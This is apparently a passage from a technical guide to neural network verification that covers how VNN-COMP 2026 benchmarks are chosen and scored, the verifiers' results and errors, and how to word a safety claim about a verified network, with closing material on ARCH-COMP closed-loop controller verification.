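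Proposers don't need to enter a verifier. Since 2022, a competing team has been able to endorse an outsider's benchmark, which made it easier for companies to contribute. In 2026, proposals were open from April to June, and teams submitted their verifiers in mid-July. Brix and colleagues tell proposers to expect questions and requests for changes before the verifiers are due, as developers try to get their programs to read the new files.

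### Choosing the instances

A task does not help compare verifiers if all of them or none of them can solve it, so Brix and colleagues advise proposers to aim between these extremes. Many proposers do this by testing a large number of candidate properties and discarding the ones that are too easy.

For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. Konstantin Kaulen selected properties for a benchmark of certifiably trained networks by how long α,β-CROWN had run on them. For each of the six classifiers in the previous section, Kaulen picked two properties that the verifier had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. As a result, α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 30% of the benchmark's instances, compared with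 5% of the properties for the full test sets.

For this reason, the share of properties that verifiers prove in a benchmark is not an estimate of how robust its networks are. That estimate requires results for an unfiltered sample, such as the certified accuracies that Kaulen measured before the selection.

Filtering can also make wrong verdicts harder to notice. For its vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed properties that were easy to prove and nearly every property that a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 starting points could refute. That left few or no false properties that could expose an unsound verifier, and Marabou's unsound results on this benchmark went unnoticed in 2023. The team's CIFAR-100 benchmark makes unsound verifiers easier to catch because about 18% of its instances have known adversarial examples, which the team kept for this purpose.

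In the power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the size of the property's input region and the permitted error until a simple PGD attack no longer found a counterexample easily. This makes the tasks usefully difficult, but it means the permitted error doesn't necessarily match what a grid operator would tolerate.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes old tasks harder without changing their answers. It rewrites a network so that ReLUs whose inputs always had the same sign become unstable, which forces a verifier to approximate them or split on them. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU simply outputs z. A network could compute the same number as

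2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

For z = 1 this gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and for z = 3 it gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. But each of the two new ReLUs can be on or off. Li and Nguyen applied their method to ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten tasks. Both versions of a network compute the same function, so a verifier that solves only the original has been relying on how the network was written.

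### The vote

Since 2024 the collection has had two tracks, and the teams that enter verifiers vote on which benchmarks go into each. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets at least one vote. The organisers score each track separately. A benchmark with no votes would not be scored, but this did not happen in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

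The 2026 vote put 24 benchmarks in the regular track and six in the extended one. Seven of the 24 seem to have moved up since 2025, including the power-grid benchmark, the vision transformers and a large image classifier called VGG-16. (An overview in Ladner and colleagues' report still gives these seven their old label, "extended".)

The voters' own programs will be scored, so they have a reason to prefer tasks those programs can already handle. The voting rule keeps the regular track relevant to most entrants, but it also tends to keep new kinds of property out at first. Four of the six extended benchmarks were new in 2026 and exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and two of them compare two networks or two runs of one network. In the regular track, a verifier that couldn't read some construct of the new language could use the old version of a file, but these four benchmarks have no old version. Only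 six of the 13 verifiers have a score in the extended track.

### What the collection covers

The benchmarks range from controllers with two inputs to image classifiers with more than 100,000. Some of the main areas in 2026 were:

| Area | Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Collins RUL | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 |
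| Safety certificates for control | cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| Power grids | ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 |
| Computer systems | NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 |
| Malware | MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 |
| Text | safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Traffic signs | Traffic Signs Recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 |
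| Image classification | VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

Networks with many parameters are not always hard to verify. TLLVerifyBench, by James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero and each network has only two inputs. Ferlez chose this type of network because fast verification methods exist for it, so developers can see how much slower general-purpose verifiers are.

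The power-grid networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand. A prediction can violate the grid's limits, so the second half of each network calculates the size of any violation. The properties cover four kinds of violation: power that doesn't balance at a node, lines that carry too much power, generators pushed outside their range, and voltages that are too high or too low. Each property starts from a pattern of demand with a known valid solution and lets demand vary around that pattern. The proposers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, acknowledge that these variations don't exactly follow physical laws.

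NN4Sys covers networks that replace ordinary algorithms inside computer systems. It is drawn from NN4SysBench, a larger collection covering six tasks: finding a record in a database, checking whether an item belongs to a set, estimating how many records a search will match, controlling congestion on the internet, choosing the quality of a video stream, and scheduling work across many machines. The competition uses networks for three of these tasks: two for finding database records, four for estimating the number of matches, and five for choosing video quality.

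Learned database indexes show why proofs are useful. A conventional index follows links to the exact position of a record. A learned index uses a neural network to predict the position, and because the network's output can be anything, a bad prediction could send the database to the wrong place. The property to be verified limits this error by requiring that, for every key in a given range, the predicted position falls in a corresponding range.

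The proposers had to simplify this benchmark so that verifiers could handle it. A real learned index is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Most verifiers can't analyze this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about that network does not apply to the tree that a database would use.

The object-detection benchmark, Yolo, is also a reduced version. Its network is based on the YOLOv2 detector but has a much smaller core and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. It divides each image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The property requires at least one box to keep detecting the original object with enough confidence, whatever small changes are made to the image. A network that satisfies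 it won't miss the object under those changes, but could still report other objects that aren't there.

VGG-16 is a standard classifier for ImageNet photographs. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed it as a benchmark to push verifiers towards larger networks. Some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Each instance has a 20-minute time limit, among the longest in the collection. The largest inputs are in an extended-track benchmark from Collins Aerospace, whose network takes about 1.2 million input values. That benchmark has six instances, each with a one-hour time limit.

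The traffic-sign networks pose a different difficulty because their weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. Mădălina Erașcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained them on German road signs. The most accurate network correctly classifies 96.45% of the German test images, but only 88.17% of comparable Belgian images and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The verification tasks use three images for each of three networks, at five perturbation radii. All the images are of German signs, so the tasks can't show whether the networks would work in other countries.

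### What is missing

VGG-16, added in 2022, is still the largest network in the collection. The collection does not include the billion-parameter ImageNet classifiers from the previous section, which rely on special layers rather than a general-purpose verifier. It also has no language models, since the safeNLP benchmark leaves out the language model that produces its inputs.

The vision transformers are the networks in the collection closest in design to a language model, but they are much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation, with one that is easier to verify. The networks' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is about 60%.

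In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues called verification outside classification underexplored. Their examples were object detection and image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The regular track now has at least one object detection benchmark. There was a segmentation benchmark in 2022, but it is not in the 2026 collection.

For most instances, nobody knew the right answer in advance. The exceptions are SAT ReLU and the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench. An instance that no verifier has ever settled could be true or false, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

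The collection is not well suited to measuring progress over the years either, because the benchmarks change and teams tune their verifiers to the current ones. The organisers kept one benchmark from 2020 as an unscored extra in the next two editions, but by 2022 verifiers had solved nearly all of it. Brix and colleagues proposed carrying one hard benchmark forward each year and counting it towards the score. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues still listed benchmarks for tracking progress as a future idea. ACAS Xu comes closest to serving this purpose, but the 2022 edition left it out, and three verifiers now solve every instance.

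Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions for 23 of the 30 benchmarks and are waiting for the other seven, which include MalBeWare and the Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs. Anyone can run these seven because the files are public, but without descriptions it is hard to judge what a proof would mean in practice.

### Where to look things up

The VNN-COMP website links to the benchmarks, verifiers and reports for each year. The latest report describes the application, networks and properties of most benchmarks, so someone looking for a particular kind of property can start there and then download the files. Because the files are arranged by year, it is easy to repeat a past competition, but a benchmark that is no longer used appears only in the files for earlier years. In 2026 the organisers published the platform they run the competition on, so research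 groups can run the same tasks on their own servers.

The *Benchmarks repository in the VNN-LIB format* includes some older control tasks, such as aircraft collision avoidance and one-dimensional hovering. Three others come from the 2022 competition: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft on the moon, and flying an unmanned aircraft behind a manned one. The tasks are small and mostly from 2022, so they are more useful for trying out a new verifier than for comparing the best ones.

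Many verifiers support only some types of layer, so a user might install several before finding one that can handle a given network. The VNN-LIB Solver Database, launched in 2026, is meant to prevent this. Verifiers that conform to VNN-LIB 2.0 have a "supports" command, which prints a list of what the program can do. The database's software installs each registered verifier once, runs that command, stores the output and deletes the verifier.

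Users search the stored answers with a small program called vnnfilter:

```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

For example, a user can search for verifiers that handle convolutions, the layers that most image classifiers use, and properties that involve polynomials. Every search criterion is optional. Developers add a verifier by submitting an installation script and a short file about who wrote it. An automatic process then installs the verifier and posts its list of capabilities so that everyone can check the entry before it goes into the database.

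The entries are only as reliable as the verifiers' own lists. They show what a program accepts, but not whether it is fast or correct. For example, a verifier with the average-pooling bug that SoundnessBench exposed could correctly list average pooling as supported. Users therefore need benchmark results to choose among the programs that the search returns. Verifiers without the "supports" command don't appear in the results.

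Researchers who verify a network's program code instead of an ONNX file can use NeuroCodeBench 2.0, by Edoardo Manino and colleagues. Manino hosts the SAT ReLU networks in the same place.

ARCH-COMP, the International Competition on Verifying Continuous and Hybrid Systems, has had a category for neural network controllers every year since 2019. A VNN-COMP instance usually concerns a single run of a network. In ARCH-COMP's closed-loop tasks, the network's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A typical task is to check whether a network-controlled car keeps a safe distance from the car in front over a given period. The proposer has to supply the network, a model of how the car moves, a set of starting states and a length of time.

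This kind of analysis showed that the ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe, although many of its single-step properties hold. The certificates in cersyve make the analysis unnecessary, but without one a verifier has to follow the loop through time, and errors in its bounds can grow with each step. CORA and NNV can do both kinds of analysis, so their developers can use tasks from both competitions.

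## Comparing verifiers on the shared benchmarks

In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers ran 13 verifiers on the shared benchmarks and ranked them. Using the ranking to choose a verifier requires understanding the scoring, because a low-ranked verifier can still suit a particular network, and a verifier can earn points for verdicts it has not proved.

### How the score works

A verifier gets 10 points for every correct verdict, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". Speed earns no bonus. On ACAS Xu, for example, a verifier called ACT from the University of New South Wales gave 178 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones, which comes to

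178 × 10 − 3 × 150 = 1,330 points

The organisers then divide each verifier's total on a benchmark by the highest total any verifier reached on it, and multiply by 100. The highest total on ACAS Xu was 1,860 points, which three verifiers earned, so ACT's score there is 71.5. A negative total counts as zero. A verifier's final score is the sum of its scores on the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, so the maximum is 2,400.

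Because of the penalty, most guesses lose points on average. A verifier that is right with probability p gains an average of 10p − 150(1 − p) points by answering, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. The threshold is lower in practice for unsat verdicts, because the organisers count an unsat verdict as wrong only if some verifier submits a valid counterexample.

Every benchmark has the same weight, so an instance is worth more in a benchmark with fewer instances. Each of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP is worth about 0.09 points, and each of the 12 in cersyve is worth about 8.3.

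### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 3,373 instances of the regular track:

| Verifier | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
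| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 53% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 61% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 50% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 46% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances and had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also won the extended track, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574 and PyRAT's 478.

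Vibecheck came second, although Claude Code wrote most of it over two months, mainly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 benchmarks, beat it on two and lost to it on nine. The Stony Brook University group that entered Vibecheck also entered nnenum, a verifier it has developed for years, which came eleventh. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, even on SAT ReLU, where the organisers know the correct verdict for all 100 instances.

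More than half of the 65-point gap between the top two verifiers comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. That difference of 14 instances accounts for 38.9 points, whereas 14 instances on safeNLP would have been worth 1.3 points.

Lower in the ranking, a team's place depends heavily on how many benchmarks it entered. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and it entered 11 benchmarks. Its average score on them was 91, slightly better than PyRAT's on the same 11, but it came seventh because it scored nothing on the other 13. The scoring rule can also change the order. NNV and nnenum swapped places when Kaulen and colleagues tried an alternative rule in their report on the 2025 competition.

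The score also leaves out speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 1 second, α,β-CROWN 2.4, NeuralSAT 11 and NNV 98, and each got 10 points. Such differences will matter to a user with 10,000 images to verify, though perhaps not to one with a single property to prove. Time limits can also determine the result of a benchmark. Four verifiers proved 15 of the 18 properties of the large image classifier VGG-16 in about a minute or less each. α,β-CROWN took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on each of the other three, just under the 1,200-second limit.

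### Wrong answers

The organisers' count of wrong answers combines two kinds of failure, both of which carry a 150-point penalty. A verifier may have reported a false property as proved, which is dangerous, or submitted a counterexample that did not pass the official check, which is mostly a nuisance.

Nearly all of Agate's 955 wrong answers seem to be of the harmless kind. Its developer, David Shriver, entered an early, unfinished version. He explains that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it. The results fit this account well, since Agate received no credit for any counterexample, and on safeNLP it had 661 wrong answers where other verifiers found 662 counterexamples. But the bug can't explain all the wrong answers. On three benchmarks, Agate had more of them than there were properties α,β-CROWN hadn't proved, so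 at least 14 of the 955 concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

NeuralSAT missed third place because of 94 wrong answers, 86 on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples. Its total on each benchmark fell below zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished with about 1,866 points, ahead of PyRAT. Negative totals count as zero, which limited the loss. On safeNLP, its 963 correct answers offset only 64 of the 86 wrong ones, and the other 22 did not lower its score further.

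α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench too. It settled 59 of the 60 instances correctly and still lost to Vibecheck, which settled 53 and made no error.

### Points without a proof

A verifier can earn points without proving anything. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's output range by sampling the input region evenly, then using numerical optimisers to push the most extreme outputs further. The true range may still be wider, so its unsat verdicts are unsound, as its developer acknowledges.

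On ACAS Xu, the organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 115 unsat verdicts and no errors. It scored 84.4, well above ACT, which solved 21 more instances but made three errors. On two other benchmarks, with two and four inputs, SobolBox and α,β-CROWN both solved every instance.

These verdicts were almost certainly right. SobolBox received credit for 204 unsat verdicts across the regular track, and 195 of them were on benchmarks where other verifiers settled every instance. The other nine were on the vehicle image generation benchmark, where SobolBox also gave two wrong answers. α,β-CROWN proved only eight properties there, so SobolBox apparently received credit for one that α,β-CROWN could not settle.

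Sampling works well when a network has few inputs, and the scoring rule rewards it. But the evidence that SobolBox was right comes from the other verifiers that ran on the same benchmarks. If a user runs it alone on a new network and its careful search finds no counterexample, that is the same kind of evidence as a failed adversarial attack. Ladner and colleagues' long-term remedy is to require verifiers to submit a checkable proof with every unsat verdict.

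### How far a basic verifier gets

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits a problem into cases, to find out how much of the collection needs an advanced verifier. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46% of the total, on a machine without a graphics processor.

That figure depends a lot on safeNLP, which supplied 823 of the 1,551. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple settled 32%. It was also much better at refuting properties than at proving them. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A sophisticated verifier is therefore useful mostly for the additional properties it can prove.

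SoundnessBench is an exception, as its designers intended. SuperSimple's attack found none of the planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

Kaulen also wanted SuperSimple to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. The clearest case is MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers. SuperSimple settled 149 of its 150 instances and α,β-CROWN settled all 150, so the benchmark no longer helps in choosing between the leading verifiers.

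Of the 60 instances that Kaulen drew from current certified networks, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. Kaulen's selection favoured hard instances, so 38 out of 60 is not α,β-CROWN's usual success rate on such networks. Still, even the best verifier leaves many properties of small, modern image classifiers undecided after several minutes each, although these networks were trained with a method meant to make them easy to verify.

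### Teams that write the tasks

Many competitors also supply benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. Stanley Bak, who works on Vibecheck and nnenum, helped propose three more. The developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple proposed one each, so at least 13 of the 24 come from people who also entered a verifier. These entrants know their own networks well and may choose tasks that suit their methods.

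The published scores allow a rough test of whether α,β-CROWN benefits from the seven benchmarks its own team proposed. It scores 100 on each of the other 17, and leaving out the seven slightly increases its lead over Vibecheck, from 65 points to about 67, so its first place doesn't depend on them. They matter more to its lead over PyRAT, which averages 84 on the 17 and 54 on the seven. Half of that 530-point gap comes from fewer than a third of the benchmarks. The team may have chosen benchmarks that favour its tool, or it may simply propose hard problems.

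Some of VNN-COMP's organisers also compete in it. According to its website, the general chairs for 2026 were Bak and Taylor Johnson, who between them belong to the teams behind four of the 13 entries. Three of the four evaluation chairs worked on CORA or SuperSimple. Several rules limit the advantage organisers could gain. The teams vote on the benchmarks, a random seed selects the final instances where a benchmark allows it, and every verifier runs automatically on rented machines. The organisers have also published the instances, results, scoring scripts and evaluation platform, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

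### Tuning for each benchmark

Teams may choose different settings for different benchmarks. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, for instance by starting with exact or approximate sets depending on the size of the network. The α,β-CROWN team maintains a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results.

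A user with a new network doesn't get this help. Kaulen points out that the leading verifiers are complex to configure, which is one reason he built a simple one. The NeuralSAT team says its verifier needs no tuning. If so, the 78% of instances it settled is a fairer guide to what a new user can expect than the tuned results are for other verifiers.

Nobody has measured how much of each score in the 2026 ranking comes from tuning. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

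### Two hundred unchecked proofs

The strangest result of 2026 was on the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in about one second each. The next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 and needed up to 70 seconds for some of them.

Results on two benchmarks cast doubt on ACT's proofs. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, it proved 35 properties where α,β-CROWN proved 127, so it doesn't have a general advantage on images. On a benchmark of slanted handwritten digits with eight false properties, it found one counterexample and gave seven wrong answers. The totals don't show whether those seven were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network. This check should reveal badly wrong bounds, but it could miss an error elsewhere in the program.

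The competition was unlikely to catch a mistake here, because filtering had left the benchmark with few or no false properties. The α,β-CROWN team, which prepared the benchmark, acknowledges that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers, and no one noticed Marabou's unsound results on it in 2023. No one has refuted any of ACT's 200 verdicts, and they may be correct. An obvious next step is to run ACT on the vision transformers in the original SoundnessBench, where the counterexamples are known.

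ACT's result lowered every other verifier's score on the benchmark, because the organisers divide each verifier's total by the highest total. Without it, α,β-CROWN would have scored 2,382.5 in the regular track instead of 2,344.0, but the ranking would have been the same.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

α,β-CROWN settled every instance on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On LinearizeNN, which concerns a taxiing aircraft, nine of the 13 verifiers did so. These benchmarks still help developers find bugs and show newcomers what they have to catch up with, but they can't separate the best verifiers.

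ReluSplitter rewrites the networks in older tasks to make the tasks harder, and this has worked against most verifiers. NeuralSAT, from the same university as ReluSplitter, settled 108 of the 120 instances, PyRAT 94 and Bright 82. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, so the benchmark was already too easy for the top two.

Some benchmarks, by contrast, show only how well verifiers find counterexamples, not how well they prove properties. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign networks. Each verifier refuted at most 36 and left at least nine undecided.

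### Missing answers

Because most instances have no known answer, the organisers put the burden of proof on the verifier that claims a violation. Even so, opposite verdicts on the same instance both earned points in an extended-track benchmark about a car's adaptive cruise control. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for refuting 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one instance was credited as both proved and refuted. The organisers penalised nobody, so the counterexample was presumably one of the borderline cases in which the official check lets both sides keep their points.

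Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known verdicts as ground truth, and they want a more rigorous evaluation of soundness. Until then, agreement between verifiers is the main evidence that an unsat verdict is right, and this evidence is strongest when the verifiers share no code.

### A comparison outside the competition

König and colleagues compared verifiers from a user's point of view. They assembled 79 networks and tested a broad range of local robustness properties with verifiers that run on CPUs and GPUs. They contrast this with the competition, where developers carefully adapt their verifiers to the benchmarks.

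Since no verifier was best on every instance, König and colleagues measured how well the verifiers complement each other. They used the Shapley value, which averages how much a verifier adds to every possible group of the others. Suppose verifier A settles 80 instances and verifier B settles 30, including 20 that A cannot settle. Together they settle 100. A adds 80 if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second, so its value is 75. B adds 30 or 20, so its value is 25. If A could also settle all 30 of B's instances, B's value would fall to 15.

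This finding supports using a portfolio, which means running several verifiers on the same task or choosing one to suit the instance. In the 2026 competition, however, α,β-CROWN came first or joint first almost everywhere. The two findings are compatible because the study, published in 2024, tested older versions, covered only local robustness, and ran the verifiers without their developers' tuning for each network. The lack of tuning makes the study closer to a user's situation.

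König and colleagues also confirmed that most verifiers support only networks with ReLUs. The 2026 results suggest that support for other nonlinear functions is still limited outside the leading group. On the power-grid networks, which contain sigmoids, sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 instances and Vibecheck 66, while NeuralSAT settled 48, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19.

### Choosing a verifier

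The overall ranking is less useful for this than the results on the benchmark that most resembles one's own network and property. The table gives the number of instances settled by the four highest-ranked verifiers:

| Network or property | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network with five inputs (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
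| Stability of a neural controller (lsnc) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium-sized image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| Image classifier with certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| Very large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Vision transformer | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Object detector (Yolo) | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Comparison of two networks (ACAS Xu) | 50 | 50 | 38 | 40 | did not enter |

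For a small network, the choice of verifier has little effect on the verdicts, so users can choose by speed and licence. For a large image classifier or a network with an unusual layer, α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice and Vibecheck the second.

Licensing can rule out some verifiers. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some benchmarks, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT also list it. CORA and NNV require MATLAB. PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research. n2v, a new Python successor to NNV, is fully open source and entered every benchmark, but proved less than a third as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

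The choice of verifier also depends on the purpose. Someone who mainly wants to find failures can start with SuperSimple, which needs no licence and little setup, and use a stronger verifier for the properties it doesn't settle. Someone who needs proofs should try two or three verifiers with their standard settings on a sample of their own instances, because the competition results come from tuned versions. If most instances time out, using a smaller region or a network trained for verification may help more than trying another verifier.

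An important proof is worth checking with a second verifier that uses different code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so they can all make the same mistake, as they did with average pooling. PyRAT is a better cross-check because it relies on zonotopes. Its developers say it also accounts for floating-point rounding, but only on a CPU, and they chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition. A user who wants that guarantee has to run PyRAT on a CPU, which is slower, and may settle fewer properties than PyRAT did in the competition.

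## Using a proved property in a safety claim

A proof covers one network, one property and one set of inputs, which is narrower than most people would expect from the word "verified". An accurate claim therefore has to state all three, along with the assumptions behind the proof.

### Wording the claim

Property 1 of ACAS Xu concerns a distant and much slower intruder. An accurate claim about one of the 45 networks could read:

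The network in ACASXU_run2a_1_1_batch_2000.onnx gives "clear of conflict" a score below 1,500 for every input in which the intruder is 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet away and flies at 0 to 60 feet per second, while the aircraft it advises flies at 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second. Both angle inputs may take any value from −3.141592 to 3.141592 radians. The VNN-COMP 2026 version of α,β-CROWN proved this, and PyRAT and Vibecheck gave the same result. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding on the aircraft's computer. It also does not cover faulty sensor readings, inputs outside these ranges, or the effect of following the advice for several seconds.

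The claim names the file because retraining a network, or storing its weights with less precision, produces a different function. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, identifies the file more reliably than a name does. The verifier's version matters because developers may later find bugs in it. When SoundnessBench exposed the error in average pooling, anyone who had recorded the version could work out which older proofs to repeat.

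A claim that covers rounding must also name the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples in 2026 by running the networks on a CPU with fixed software versions (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12).

"The model is robust" omits the test images, the size of the allowed change and the number of images on which the verifier timed out. A fuller claim for the CNN-7 classifier trained for 2/255 is that it has been proved to keep its correct answer on 6,604 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when no colour value changes by more than 2/255, and that α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 658.

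The word "robust" can even be misleading. ARCH-COMP, the competition for neural network controllers, has two controllers for a double pendulum, which its organisers call "less robust" and "more robust". In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), two tools proved the less robust controller's property, and three tools refuted the more robust controller's property. The results don't conflict, because the more robust controller had to keep the pendulum within tighter limits.

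Anyone making the claim also has to show that the product runs the verified file and runs it correctly. On a graphics processor, small programs called kernels do the network's arithmetic, and they can have bugs. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that a new tool proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs.

If the network runs on another company's servers, the user can't inspect the file. Cryptography may help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Such a proof does not establish that the response is safe.

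### From one decision to a sequence

As Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu showed, a proof about a single run of a network doesn't cover the loop between a controller and its machine. They worked backwards from collisions, but most tools work forwards, a method called closed-loop reachability analysis:

1. Describe all the possible starting states as a set, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using a method such as CROWN or zonotopes.
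3. Use the machine's equations of motion to enclose every state it could pass through before the network runs again.
4. Check whether the enclosure contains an unsafe state.
5. Take the states at the end of the step as the new starting set, and repeat until the time is up.

If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the machine stays safe for that length of time. If one does, the cause may be a real violation or an enclosure that is too large. The tool can then split the starting set into smaller pieces, or simulate individual runs to look for a real violation.

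Enclosures grow quickly if the tool doesn't track how the controller's output depends on the state. Suppose a cart's position x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves it by u = −x/2. Its distance from the centre halves every time, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the centre. But a tool that records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 has to allow for x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, so its range for x grows to ±1.5 after one step and to about ±58 after ten.

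The tools in the competition avoid this by expressing later states as formulas in terms of the starting state. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which add products and powers of the coefficients to an ordinary zonotope. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed margin of error.

### The 2026 closed-loop results

Four tools attempted the 12 benchmarks in 2026. The organisers don't rank them, but the results of the three that attempted most of the tasks show how far the methods reach:

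| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, has results for six tasks, but it analysed a slightly different system. It models the network as responding continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the network responds at fixed intervals. Because of this difference, immrax found a violation in a single-pendulum task for which the other three tools proved the property.

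Some of the proofs also covered a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies. To prove that a controller balances a pole on a cart, CORA had to shrink each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. For a quadrotor, CORA proved the full property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

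No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys its speed limit, although simulations suggest that it does. The limit depends on the distance to the other craft, and calculating it involves square roots, which makes it harder to check than a simple range.

Training a controller with verification in mind can also make it faster to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that an ordinary controller steers a robot around an obstacle to its goal, but 2.3 seconds to prove the same for a controller trained on whole sets of states.

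All these controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Progress has also been slow. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools' verdicts have hardly changed, although JuliaReach has become much faster.

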